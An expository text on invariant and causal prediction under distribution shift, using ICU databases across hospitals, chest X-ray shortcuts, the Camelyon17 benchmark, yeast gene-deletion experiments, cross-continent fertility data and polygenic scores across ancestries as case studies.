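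Suppose that half of all patients are severely ill and have a 40% risk of death, that the others have a 4% risk, and that a drug halves either risk. One hospital gives the drug to 80% of its severely ill patients and nobody else, and 20% of its treated patients die, compared with 10% of its untreated patients. A second hospital treats half of its patients regardless of severity, and 11% of the treated die, compared with 22% of the untreated. Drug use alone therefore predicts a higher risk of death in the first hospital and a lower risk in the second. The relationship between severity alone and death also varies, since 24% of severely ill patients die in the first hospital and 30% in the second. Patients with the same severity and treatment have the same risk in both hospitals.

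**Patient selection** produces only covariate shift when it depends on features in the model, such as age. Selection that depends on unrecorded frailty breaks invariance, as in the earlier example. A rule for building the dataset can also select different patients in different places. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) predicted death in intensive care and left out everyone who died or was discharged within 30 hours. This kept 69% of stays in a Boston database but only 40% in a Swiss one, where stays are shorter. The remaining Swiss patients were presumably too ill to leave quickly.

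**Missing variables** can turn a stable relation into an unstable one, as happened with the language feature in the Californian income data. Two of the Chinese databases that Londschien and colleagues used have very few measurements of mean arterial pressure, which helps define circulatory failure. The absence of a value is also informative, because staff order tests when they are worried. Rockenschaub and colleagues point out that a local sepsis protocol may prescribe certain tests, and a model can then predict sepsis from the fact that staff ordered them. That will fail where the protocol differs. Both groups nevertheless gave their models indicators of which values were missing.

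**Disease frequency** varies a lot between hospitals. In Rockenschaub and colleagues' data, acute kidney injury occurred in 18.6% of eligible stays in Amsterdam and 41.7% in Boston. If recorded age and severity explain such a gap, P(Y | X) is unaffected. For a model that reads scans, the gap is at best label shift, which still changes P(Y | X).

**Diagnostic criteria** are the most damaging difference, because the same patient gets different outcome labels in different databases. Rockenschaub and colleagues' definition of sepsis required a suspected infection, which in two databases meant antibiotics plus a microbiological culture. The other two had little or no culture data, so antibiotics alone counted. The researchers also had to drop 80 of the 208 hospitals in one American database because these had no recorded sepsis cases, which suggests poor recording more than an absence of sepsis.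 No choice of features can fix these problems, so the developer has to make the definitions agree or model the difference.

A hospital label combines all six differences, and data may not be enough to separate them. In chest X-rays that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied, 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network in Indiana. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Patient selection and diagnostic criteria could therefore both explain the higher rate, and nobody knows how much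 each contributed.

### Hospital, ward, scanner or year

The best unit to treat as an environment is one across which the unstable features change but the outcome mechanism does not. The unit should also match the intended use. A developer who wants to predict in new hospitals needs training data that vary between hospitals, while one who wants to predict next year's patients in the same hospital needs data that vary between years.

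A single hospital may contain several environments. Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to tell whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model predicting pneumonia could gain accuracy by recognising the machine. Treating Mount Sinai as one environment hides this shortcut, which would also be available to a model built for that hospital alone.

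Scanner identity is a good marker for images if patients reach a given scanner for reasons unrelated to their disease, because the scanner then affects only the pixels. That condition does not always hold. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* raises the case of an X-ray machine that staff use only in a COVID-19 ward, so that its signature in the images would reveal the diagnosis.

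Wards have a similar drawback, because staff choose a patient's ward partly by how ill the patient looks. If they rely on signs that nobody records, patients with the same recorded features have different risks in different wards, and a stable feature may look unstable. Ward labels also vary widely across the databases in Londschien and colleagues' training data. The large American database eICU has 331 wards, the Amsterdam one has three, and the Swiss one has no ward labels.

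Years are easy to record and capture changes in software and patient mix. But treatment may improve over time, which changes the outcome for a given severity unless the features include the treatment. Comparing years within one hospital also can't show how charting differs in other hospitals. Environments larger than a hospital average over the differences among the hospitals they contain. Treating eICU as a single environment, for example, combines 207 hospitals by Londschien and colleagues' count.

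### Nine intensive-care databases

Londschien and colleagues combined nine intensive-care databases from three continents, with 400,000 patients and 10 million observations. They call their study the largest application so far of a causality-inspired method to medical prediction. The six core databases were eICU, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV (from the same Boston hospital, before and after it changed its record system), and one each from Amsterdam, Salzburg and Switzerland. The main comparison used the other three only as targets, because their patients or variables differed most. These came from 12 hospitals around Chicago, a children's hospital in Zhejiang, and a hospital in Zigong whose database includes only patients with suspected infections.

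Models tested on a core target trained on the other five core databases, and models tested on the three very different targets trained on all six core databases. This test is slightly easier than it looks because a model tested on one Boston database has trained on patients from the same hospital in other years.

The models predicted creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead and lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, 4 hours ahead. They also predicted acute kidney injury within 48 hours and circulatory failure within 8 hours. They were trained with anchor regression, in a linear version and a new version that uses boosted decision trees. Here, anchor regression penalizes differences in average error between databases, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. At γ = 1 there is no penalty, which is the same as training on the pooled data.

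For creatinine, the penalty reduced the tree model's squared error by about 1% on eICU, MIMIC-III, and the Swiss and Chicago databases, and about 3% on the children's hospital data. The linear model improved by 1% to 3% on Salzburg, Zigong and the children's hospital, and by less on eICU and MIMIC-III. For acute kidney injury, the tree model's area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare events, improved by about 1% on some targets and 4% on the children's hospital. These gains are for favourable values of γ, which a developer would not know in advance.

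A gain of 1% is small compared with how much errors varied between databases, but it can be worth a lot of data collection. Londschien and colleagues asked how many local patients a model trained only on the target's own data would need to match the external model. The penalty roughly doubled that number for the tree model on MIMIC-III and for the linear model on eICU, Salzburg and Zigong. The percentage gain was largest at the children's hospital, but hardly anyone should use the external model there, because fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match it even with the penalty.

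#### Which variable should mark the environment?

Most of the study used database identity as the marker. For lactate, Londschien and colleagues also tried three others: a finer marker that combined the database with ward, year, insurance and type of admission, then diagnosis codes, and then patient identity. With each of these markers, some γ above 1 improved the linear model on Salzburg, Chicago and the children's hospital. The tree model's results were similar but noisier.

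The success of diagnosis codes is surprising because hospitals usually assign them at the end of the stay, when the outcome may already have influenced them. This violates an assumption of the theory. Londschien and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates some violations, which helps developers who have no ideal marker. But the result also weakens the causal interpretation. If marking individual patients helps too, the gains may come less from finding what hospitals have in common than from a more general benefit of the penalty.

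#### Choosing the penalty

In theory, γ should reflect how much larger the shift to the new hospital is than the shifts among the training hospitals, but nobody knows this for a hospital without data. Leave-one-environment-out testing on the core databases usually gave a γ between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for another core database but too small for the three very different ones. Choosing γ by the worst database instead of the average is also difficult, because some databases are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to any shift. The developer can't simply guess γ from experience either, because in the linear model the best γ fell about tenfold when the ordinary regularisation penalty on large coefficients was made ten times stronger.

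#### How many local patients are available?

The study's most practical result concerns hospitals that have some data of their own. There are three regimes:

1. With very few local patients, the best choice is the external model as it stands.
2. With more, it is better to refit the external model on local data. For a linear model this means estimating new coefficients while penalising their distance from the external ones. For trees it means keeping the splits and updating the predicted values at the ends of the branches.
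3. With many, it is best to ignore the external data and train locally.

The boundaries vary by task and hospital. For the core databases other than Salzburg, the external data were as useful as data from roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and stopped helping once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. For creatinine or lactate at the children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients. A general adult unit with data from a few hundred patients should therefore start from an external model, while a children's unit may do better with its own data almost immediately.

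### Why other clinical studies found less

Rockenschaub and colleagues used four of the same sources (Amsterdam, Switzerland, eICU and MIMIC-IV), with 334,812 stays in total, and reached a more negative conclusion. They trained neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis, and measured the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random one who does not, so 0.5 is chance. Moving a model to a new source lowered the AUROC by up to 0.21. Training on the other three sources together recovered much of the loss and usually did about as well as training on the best single source, although the pooled models often overestimated risk.

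They then compared pooled training with five methods designed for transfer. None was consistently better. These are the AUROCs for acute kidney injury with two of the methods, each model having trained on the three other sources:

| Target | Amsterdam | Switzerland | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| VREx (penalises unequal errors across sources) | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.656 | 0.746 |
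| GroupDRO (gives most weight to the worst source) | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.833 |

VREx produced the largest gain in the study, on the Swiss data, but large losses on the other three datasets. A developer with no Swiss outcomes could not have known whether to expect a gain or a loss there. GroupDRO was never significantly worse than pooled training, but it was significantly better in only 2 of 12 comparisons.

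In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) used regions of the United States as environments. They trained on pooled data from eICU patients in the Midwest, West and Northeast and predicted deaths in the South. The pooled model reached an AUROC of 0.879 there, compared with 0.852 for a model trained on southern patients. An invariance method therefore had no lost performance to recover, and strengthening the invariance penalty made predictions worse. Regions were poor environments for this purpose because they grouped hospitals without separating the ones that differ.

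Performance did drop on their chest X-rays. For pneumonia, a model trained on pooled American data scored 0.718 on a dataset from outside the United States, compared with 0.841 for a model trained on that dataset. The best of seven specialised methods reached 0.756, but the pooled model's score varied by about 0.05 between repeated runs, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

Zhang and colleagues also added an artificial feature to the eICU data, a copy of the outcome with some entries flipped. When the copy was wrong for about 10% of training patients and 90% of test patients, pooled training scored 0.305 and the best method scored 0.400, both below chance. Without the artificial feature, pooled training scored 0.879. When the copy was wrong about half the time in training, pooled training relied little on it and scored 0.865, which left almost no room for improvement. The specialised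 methods therefore helped only when the unstable feature predicted the outcome very well in training, and even then they recovered little of the lost performance. In another experiment, making the training regions more different from one another raised the pooled score from 0.388 to 0.556, a larger gain than switching methods usually gave.

Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, took 46 eICU hospitals with at least 500 stays each, trained a logistic regression on half of them, and tested it on each of the others. The cross-validated AUROC in the training hospitals was 0.854. In the new hospitals it ranged from 0.688 to 0.933, and the number of deaths ranged from 56% to 143% of the number predicted. Some of this spread is chance, since an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.035 in a hospital with 500 patients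 and 50 deaths. But chance is unlikely to explain the lowest value, so a good average can hide a hospital where the model does badly.

In the largest test hospital, the transferred model scored 0.849, while a model trained on local patients started at 0.614 and reached 0.796 after 2,400 patients. This fits the range Londschien and colleagues later found for the value of external data. Rescaling features by each hospital's mean and standard deviation made no noticeable difference.

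Several things explain why these studies disagree about invariance methods:

- **The size of the gap.** All eICU hospitals take part in one telemedicine programme, and with so many of them, almost every new hospital probably resembles one in the training data. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest this as the reason Zhang and colleagues found no gap. Londschien and colleagues included targets as remote as a children's hospital.
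- **The measure.** AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it does not change if every prediction in a hospital is too high by the same amount. Anchor regression penalises exactly that kind of error, and squared error detects it. This can't be the whole explanation, since Londschien and colleagues also found gains in a ranking measure.
- **The features.** Rockenschaub and colleagues left out medication and procedures, and Johnson and colleagues left out treatments altogether. Londschien and colleagues included treatments, whose relation to the outcome is especially likely to differ between hospitals.
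- **The choice of settings.** Rockenschaub and colleagues chose settings using only held-back patients from the training sources, as a real developer would have to. Londschien and colleagues report what happens across the whole range of γ.

The gains are also small enough to go undetected. None of the four studies gives a reason to expect a large improvement over pooled training in an ordinary adult intensive-care unit. Adding more varied hospitals to the training data is probably the safer choice.

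### Shortcuts in medical images

Pooling data across hospitals can do harm when the outcome is much more common in one hospital than in another. Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from both hospitals, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score was higher because the network could identify the hospital and assign a higher risk to everyone from Mount Sinai. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives 0.861.

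A network trained to recognise which of the two hospitals an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of images from each. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but it was not essential. On average, 36 of 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would not have hidden the source.

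To test whether the difference in frequency caused the shortcut, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% overall had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% in both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new images from them and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the shortcut raised the first score to 0.899 and lowered the Indiana score to 0.641. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. With the original data, the network trained on both hospitals still did at least as well in Indiana (0.815) as networks trained on one (0.725 and 0.756), so the shortcut did not cancel the benefit of more varied data.

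Choosing similar hospitals does not prevent such shortcuts. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. The researchers expected fewer shortcuts in data from a single region, but models trained on such data also did well on internal test data and poorly on data from elsewhere.

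The Camelyon17 benchmark removes differences in disease frequency by design. The task is to decide whether the centre of a small image of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The original collection has 1,000 slides from five hospitals, 50 of them with tumours marked by pathologists, and its original training and test sets both mixed all five hospitals. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, separates them. It cuts the 50 marked slides into 455,954 patches and balances tumour and normal patches within each hospital and split, so that knowing the hospital reveals nothing about the outcome:

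| Split | Hospitals | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | 302,436 |
| Validation, same hospitals | same 3 | 33,560 |
| Validation, new hospital | 1 | 34,904 |
| Test, new hospital | 1 | 85,054 |

*Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports that the hospitals still differ mainly in how each laboratory stains its tissue, and also in imaging procedures and patient populations. The benchmark therefore mostly tests differences in equipment, which don't change the disease or its definition. That makes hospitals close to ideal environments here, but pooled training still fails. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a standard network correctly classified 96.6% of new patches from the training hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% of patches from the two new hospitals, where guessing would give 50%. Invariance methods have not easily solved the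 problem. Zhang and colleagues note that the two methods in the original WILDS tests were more than 10% less accurate than pooled training on this task.

The benchmark provides less evidence than its number of patches suggests. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that the 85,054 test patches come from 10 slides in one hospital, and that each training hospital also contributed 10 slides. Staining varies between slides as well as between hospitals, so a result on this test set may partly reflect those particular slides.

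### When nobody recorded the environment

Hospitals often release data without saying which ward, scanner or site each case came from. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that, in general, we can't infer these environments from the features and outcomes without further assumptions or information.

Their example has two yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome. In the pooled data, the first feature matches the outcome in 75% of cases and the second in 85%. There are two possible explanations:

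| | Match in environment 1 | Match in environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First explanation** | | | |
| Feature 1, a stable cause | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Feature 2, an unstable effect | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| **Second explanation** | | | |
| Feature 1, an unstable effect | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Feature 2, a stable cause | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Both explanations give the same pooled distribution, including how often the two features are both right (63.75% of cases), so more pooled data would not help to choose between them. With environment labels the answer is obvious, because only one of the match rates stays constant across environments. Lin and colleagues' theorem shows that for essentially any pooled distribution, another process with different invariant features could have produced the same data.

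Methods that infer environments must therefore rely on a guess about which features are unstable. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel proposed one such method in 2021, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL). It first trains an ordinary model, then splits the cases into groups so that the relationship between that model's predictions and the outcome differs as much as possible from group to group, and then applies invariant training to those groups. The method works if the first model relied mainly on unstable features.

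Lin and colleagues tested this on images of coloured handwritten digits. In one version the digit's shape had the stable relation to the outcome, and in the other its colour did. These are the accuracies in a new environment where the unstable relation was reversed:

| | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, no labels | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, true labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

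EIIL matched IRM when its assumption held and did far worse than pooled training when it didn't. In a hospital, the assumption is that the best predictor in the pooled data is probably a shortcut, which would be wrong if that predictor were a good severity score.

A safer approach uses an extra variable recorded with each case, such as time or location. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses this variable to divide the cases in the way that makes the current model appear least invariant, and trains the model to withstand that division. ZIN identifies the invariant features if two conditions hold, along with some technical ones. Stable features must stay stable however the cases are divided by the extra variable, and each unstable feature must prove unstable under at least one such division. Lin and colleagues proved that both conditions are necessary.

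The first condition rules out defining environments by a variable that directly causes the outcome or results from it. It also rules out assigning cases to groups one at a time, as EIIL does. If a method can put the patients who died in one group and the survivors in another, every feature looks unstable, including the true causes. For hospital records, the admission date may qualify if the features capture any change in treatment, but a diagnosis code assigned at discharge does not. Londschien and colleagues found that such codes helped, but they used anchor regression with a moderate penalty, which does not need to identify the invariant features.

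On real data, ZIN's results depended on which extra variable it used. In classifying land cover from satellite data, with Africa as the new environment, pooled training was right in 58.3% of cases. ZIN was right in 66.1% when it used location and 62.5% when it used climate. Climate partly predicts land cover itself, which violates the first condition. EIIL was right in 64.8%, so its guess was apparently good in this case.

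A newer clinical method uses medical knowledge to form the groups. *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the standard hierarchy of diagnosis codes, in which particular kinds of heart failure, for example, fall under heart failure and then under diseases of the circulation. Its algorithm, UdonCare, sets how finely to divide each branch, groups patients by the diagnoses from their earlier visits, and removes the part of each patient's representation that the group predicts. The outcome can't have influenced these earlier diagnoses, whereas it could have influenced codes from the same stay.

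They tested it on two shifts within the Boston data. One model trained on patients with public insurance (Medicare or Medicaid) and predicted for those with private insurance. Since Medicare mainly covers people over 65, this also separates older patients from younger ones. The other trained on earlier years and predicted for patients admitted after 2017. The AUROCs for predicting death were:

| | New insurance type | New years |
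|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.550 | 0.591 |
| IRM | 0.654 | 0.624 |
| UdonCare | 0.688 | 0.667 |
| Trained on the target group | 0.706 | 0.689 |

Every specialised method beat pooled training here, unlike in the studies across hospitals. But both shifts are within one hospital, so they leave out most differences in equipment and charting between institutions. Part of the apparent gain may also come from a suspiciously weak pooled baseline, whose AUROC of 0.550 is barely better than chance for predicting death from a patient's medical history.

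## Treating organisms and human populations as environments

Hospitals differ in equipment, treatment, patients and record-keeping all at once, but a biologist in a laboratory can choose how environments differ. For example, deleting one gene from yeast creates an environment that differs from ordinary yeast in one known respect. If the outcome is the activity of another gene, the biologist also knows that the deletion did not remove the outcome gene.

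Species, continents and ancestry groups are environments that nobody designed, and they differ in many mechanisms at once. These large differences help expose unstable features, but they also make it harder to believe that the outcome mechanism stayed the same.

### Yeast strains with one gene deleted

The most favourable evidence comes from a dataset on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. Peters and colleagues used it to test ICP, which reports the features common to every set that appears invariant. For each gene, they asked which other genes cause its activity.

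Each deletion strain was measured only once, so a single strain can't serve as an environment. Instead, all the ordinary yeast form one environment and the deletion strains form another. The second environment therefore mixes many different interventions, which is acceptable as long as none of them acts directly on the outcome. For this reason, it excludes any strain that lacks the outcome gene itself.

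If the method identifies gene A as a cause of gene B's activity, the strain without A can be used to test that prediction, as long as data from that strain were not used to make it. Peters and colleagues split the deletion strains into three blocks and made each prediction from the two blocks that did not contain the relevant strain. They counted a prediction as correct if B's activity in the held-out strain was in the lowest or highest 1% of its values in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of all gene pairs meet this standard, so random guesses would be correct at that rate.

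ICP made eight predictions that could be checked, and six were correct. Random guessing would get more than four of the eight right less than once in a thousand attempts. Four other methods, two of which ranked pairs of genes by correlation, each got one or two of their top eight predictions right.

The success rate depends on the settings. The original analysis made a prediction only if at least one set of features fitted the data well. With a looser cutoff for a good fit, 9 of the method's 21 predictions were correct. With the same looser cutoff, a slower version of the test got 6 out of 7 right. Every variant beat guessing, but a developer should expect closer to half than three quarters of the predictions to be correct, unless the method makes no prediction in most cases.

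Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues (2016) applied a stricter standard to the same data in *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation*. A pair qualified only if, in the strain without A, the activity of both A and B lay outside the range of all other samples. Of 9,125,430 pairs, 10,757 qualified, about 0.1%. They divided the deletions into five blocks, held out each in turn, and ranked the predictions by how often the method made them on random subsamples. The top four predictions were correct, as were 7 of the top 20. A random list of 20 would contain 0.02 correct pairs on average.

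Two examples show how the method distinguishes between gene pairs. The activity of YOL067C and YPR089W is strongly correlated in ordinary yeast, but deleting YOL067C left YPR089W within its usual range. The deletion strains had already scattered much more widely around the fitted line than ordinary yeast, a sign that the correlation might not predict the effect of a deletion. For YMR104C and YMR103C, one line fitted both environments equally well, and deleting YMR104C pushed YMR103C outside its previous range.

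Yeast gene names encode positions on the chromosomes, and the names of that second pair show that the two genes are neighbours. Three of the four top predictions involve genes that are adjacent or nearly so. Deleting a gene can disturb the DNA beside it, so some of these successes may reflect that disturbance more than any regulation of one gene by another. Meinshausen and colleagues also compared their top 20 pairs with a database of known gene interactions. Four pairs appeared there, and only one of those had shown a strong effect.

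Even environments created by an experimenter can therefore differ in unintended ways. Meinshausen and colleagues cited the unintended effects of deletions as one reason for pooling all the strains, although finer environments might have revealed more causes. All the yeast came from one set of experiments, so the tests cover new deletions but not new laboratories. In *Identifying Invariant Factors Across Multiple Environments with Kullback-Leibler Regression*, Roquero Gimenez and Zou (2020) point out that a correlation between a gene and a trait in one laboratory may come from a hidden characteristic that its samples share.

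### People sorted by geography

Researchers cannot remove a cause from a whole country, so studies of human populations use differences that already exist. Peters and colleagues also analysed 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools to find out what leads people to complete a bachelor's degree. One environment contained the pupils who lived within 10 miles of a four-year college, and the other contained the rest. Of 8,192 possible sets of features, 1,565 passed the test of invariance. Two features had a clear effect whichever of these sets the analysis used. A high test score made a degree more likely, and having a father without a degree made it less likely.

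This division relies on the assumption that distance from a college does not itself affect who gets a degree. That is strange, because economists often use distance because it affects how much education people get. A pupil who can live at home pays less to attend. If the recorded features don't capture that saving, the environment acts directly on the outcome, and the true causes may not form an invariant set.

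Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, used six continents as environments. The outcome was a country's fertility rate in a given year, and the nine candidate causes included child mortality, income, trade, schooling and urbanisation. Their reasoning resembles an earlier argument about Iran. Fertility there began to fall in 1959, after rapid economic growth began in 1955, but new ideas spread mostly after 1967, so the economic explanation fitted the timing better. A correct causal model should work in every period, and Heinze-Deml and colleagues also required it to work on every continent.

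Three sets of features passed:

- mortality under the age of five
- infant mortality, imports and urban population
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and income per person

No feature appears in all three sets, so basic ICP identifies no causes. But each set contains one of the two measures of child mortality, which are so highly correlated that either can replace the other. If the assumptions hold, at least one of the two is probably a cause of fertility, although we can't tell which from the data.

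Heinze-Deml and colleagues then left out one continent at a time and predicted how much fertility in its countries changed between 1973 and 2008. They gave each prediction as an interval and counted how often the interval contained the true change. A method designed for 90% coverage should produce intervals that contain the true change for about 90% of countries.

| Promised coverage | 95% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
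|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear ICP | 99% | 95% | 88% | 58% |
| Random forest using all nine features | 76% | 71% | 61% | 32% |
| Average change on the other continents | 95% | 88% | 68% | 36% |

The random forest, a standard machine-learning method, gave badly overconfident predictions. ICP's intervals achieved at least their stated coverage at every level, partly because they are wide, since each covers the predictions of all the accepted models. The method in the last row, which assumes that a country changed as much as countries elsewhere, uses no theory of fertility. It did nearly as well as ICP at the 90% level but fell short at 80% and 50%.

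The weakest part of the study is its use of continents as environments, which requires that a continent influence fertility only through the nine recorded features. Attitudes to family size surely differ between continents, and none of the nine features measures them. Heinze-Deml and colleagues call their choices debatable and suggest adding measures of these attitudes, using time as the environment, or allowing each continent its own baseline level of fertility. The last change would let the outcome mechanism differ between continents in a limited way.

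### From one species to another

Environments differ more when predicting from animals to humans. In 2013 Junhee Seok and colleagues compared how gene activity in blood changes in people and in mice after burns, injuries and exposure to a bacterial toxin. Among the genes that changed significantly in people, the changes in mice explained between 0% and 10% of the variation in the human changes. Two years later Keizo Takao and Tsuyoshi Miyakawa reanalysed the same data, kept only the genes that had changed significantly in both species, and found strong agreement.

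Both results can be correct, because mice and people share only some of the response. But Takao and Miyakawa's selection uses the human results, so it can't help someone predict the response in people from mouse data alone. To use a stable part of the mechanism for prediction, we have to recognise it before we have the human results.

#### Why ten rodents are not ten environments

Adding more species helps less when they are closely related, because they inherited most of their biology from a common ancestor. Suppose a relation between a gene and a disease holds in mice, rats, hamsters and seven other rodents. These are not ten independent confirmations, since a mechanism that arose in their common ancestor will appear in all ten species, whether or not humans have it.

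A simple calculation gives an idea of the loss. Suppose the strength of an effect varies between species, and its deviations from the overall average have a correlation of ρ between any two of the species studied. The average over n such species is then as informative as the average over

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten rodents and ρ = 0.9, this is 10/9.1, or about 1.1. A thousand rodents would also count for only 1.1. This is the same trap as training on two hospitals that use the same charting form.

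A test across species should hold out whole branches of the family tree, because a model trained on mice and tested on rats shows only how well it transfers within rodents. Similarly, neighbouring countries share religions, laws and trade, so Heinze-Deml and colleagues were right to leave out whole continents instead of single countries.

Relatedness is useful when the target is a close relative of the training population. A breeder predicting the traits of next year's calves, for example, doesn't need a relation that holds for all mammals. *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* (Ding, Hou and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations based on dairy breeding in which genetic predictions are more accurate for animals closely related to the training herd, and lose accuracy over the generations.

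#### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel discusses a more basic objection to inferences from animals, which he calls the extrapolator's circle. Suppose we want to use rats to learn whether a chemical causes cancer in humans. The inference is sound only if the relevant mechanism is similar in both species. But to establish this we apparently need to know the human mechanism, and if we knew that, we would not need the rats.

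Steel replies that we can compare the two species without fully knowing the human mechanism. Steel calls the method comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out each step of the mechanism in the animal, then compare the species only at the steps where they are likely to differ in ways that matter. If earlier differences can affect the outcome only through a later step, comparing that later step may be enough.

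The main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould on stored nuts and grain. It readily causes liver cancer in rats, but mice are highly resistant. The liver turns aflatoxin into a reactive compound that binds to DNA, but an enzyme can neutralise the compound first, and mice have a very effective form of that enzyme. Human livers are more like those of rats in this respect. Researchers can learn this from tissue samples, without waiting to see which people get cancer, and use it to decide which animal's results to rely on when predicting the effect in humans.

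This breaks the circle only if someone knows the animal's mechanism well enough to say where differences are likely, and if no other route to the outcome bypasses the step they compared. The method is better suited to determining whether a chemical is harmful than to estimating how many cancers a given dose will cause. In a selection diagram, it provides grounds for leaving out the S node at a particular step. Data from more animal species can't provide these grounds by themselves, because the doubt is about the one species missing from the data.

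### Human ancestry groups and the search for causal variants

Human populations are much closer to one another than humans are to mice, and geneticists have good reason to expect the same biological pathways in all of them. Geneticists also know the direction of causation. A person's DNA comes before their height or diabetes, so a trait cannot cause a genetic variant (a place in the DNA where people differ).

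Studies usually measure only a few hundred thousand genetic variants. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so nearby variants tend to occur together, which geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. A harmless measured variant may therefore predict a disease because it usually accompanies an unmeasured variant that causes the disease. These patterns differ between populations with different recent ancestors, so a measured variant that accompanies the causal one in one population may not do so in another.

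*Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter* (Li, Sesia and colleagues, 2021) uses these differences to remove misleading associations. The method generates a knockoff for each variant, which is a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other variants but is made without using the trait data. A variant that adds no information about the trait beyond the other measured variants is equally likely to look more or less important than its knockoff. A variant with a real association should usually look more important. The filter searches for variants that do so in every population, or in at least a chosen number of them, and limits the expected share of false discoveries to a chosen level such as 10%.

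This condition is weaker than invariance because the variant must carry some information about the trait in each population, but the amount may differ. Li and colleagues proved that a variant associated with the trait in every population must be a cause if two assumptions hold. The causal model must be the same everywhere, and in at least one population the variant must be unrelated to the unmeasured causes once we know the other measured variants. In that population, a variant with no effect of its own would show no association, so it would not meet the condition.

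They tested the filter on simulated traits in 50,000 people from five populations, using DNA modelled on real genomes. They hid all 50 causal variants, measured only 1% of variants, and tried to find the stretches of DNA that contained the causal ones. Pooling the populations produced too many false discoveries, especially when the stretches were short, while requiring evidence from at least three populations kept false discoveries within the 10% limit. For short stretches, the filter also found fewer of the causal variants than pooling did. When the simulated study measured more variants, pooling no longer produced excess errors, and the filter was just more conservative.

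In real data, unequal group sizes are a serious limitation. Li and colleagues divided 477,475 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, by the ancestry they reported:

| Group | Participants |
|---|---|
| British | 429,934 |
| Other European | 28,994 |
| African | 7,635 |
| Indian | 7,628 |
| Asian | 3,284 |

If an association must appear in all five groups to pass the filter, weak evidence among the 3,284 Asian participants can exclude a finding that has overwhelming support among the British participants. The filter found fewer associations than pooling did, particularly when it required more than two groups. For height and platelet count, almost all of the filter's findings matched entries in a catalogue of earlier genetic studies, compared with a smaller share of the findings from pooling. This is encouraging but weak evidence of causation, because the catalogue also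 records associations rather than causes.

### Polygenic scores along a continuum

Ancestry matters a great deal when the task is prediction rather than finding causes. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up many genetic variants, each weighted using training data that come mostly from people of European ancestry. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026) tested scores trained on people of European ancestry for smoking and other substance use in Americans of different ancestries. On average, the scores retained 36.0% of their accuracy in people of European ancestry when applied to the group with American (largely Latino) ancestry, 22.5% in the East Asian group and 3.8% in the African group. The East Asian figure covers only two of the five traits because the samples for the other three were too small.

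Ding and colleagues found that accuracy declines gradually, although figures like these suggest that it drops at the borders between groups. They trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 white British participants in the UK Biobank and applied them to 36,778 patients in Los Angeles. For each patient, they calculated the genetic distance from the centre of the training data, using 20 summary measures of overall genetic variation, and estimated the score's accuracy. Distance and accuracy had an average correlation of −0.95.

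The decline also occurs within groups. Among patients of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest tenth. Accuracy in that most distant tenth was about the same as in the closest tenth of Hispanic Latino patients, so it does not change suddenly at the conventional boundary between these groups. About 6% of the patients fit none of the groups, and a method that needs a group label could not be applied to them.

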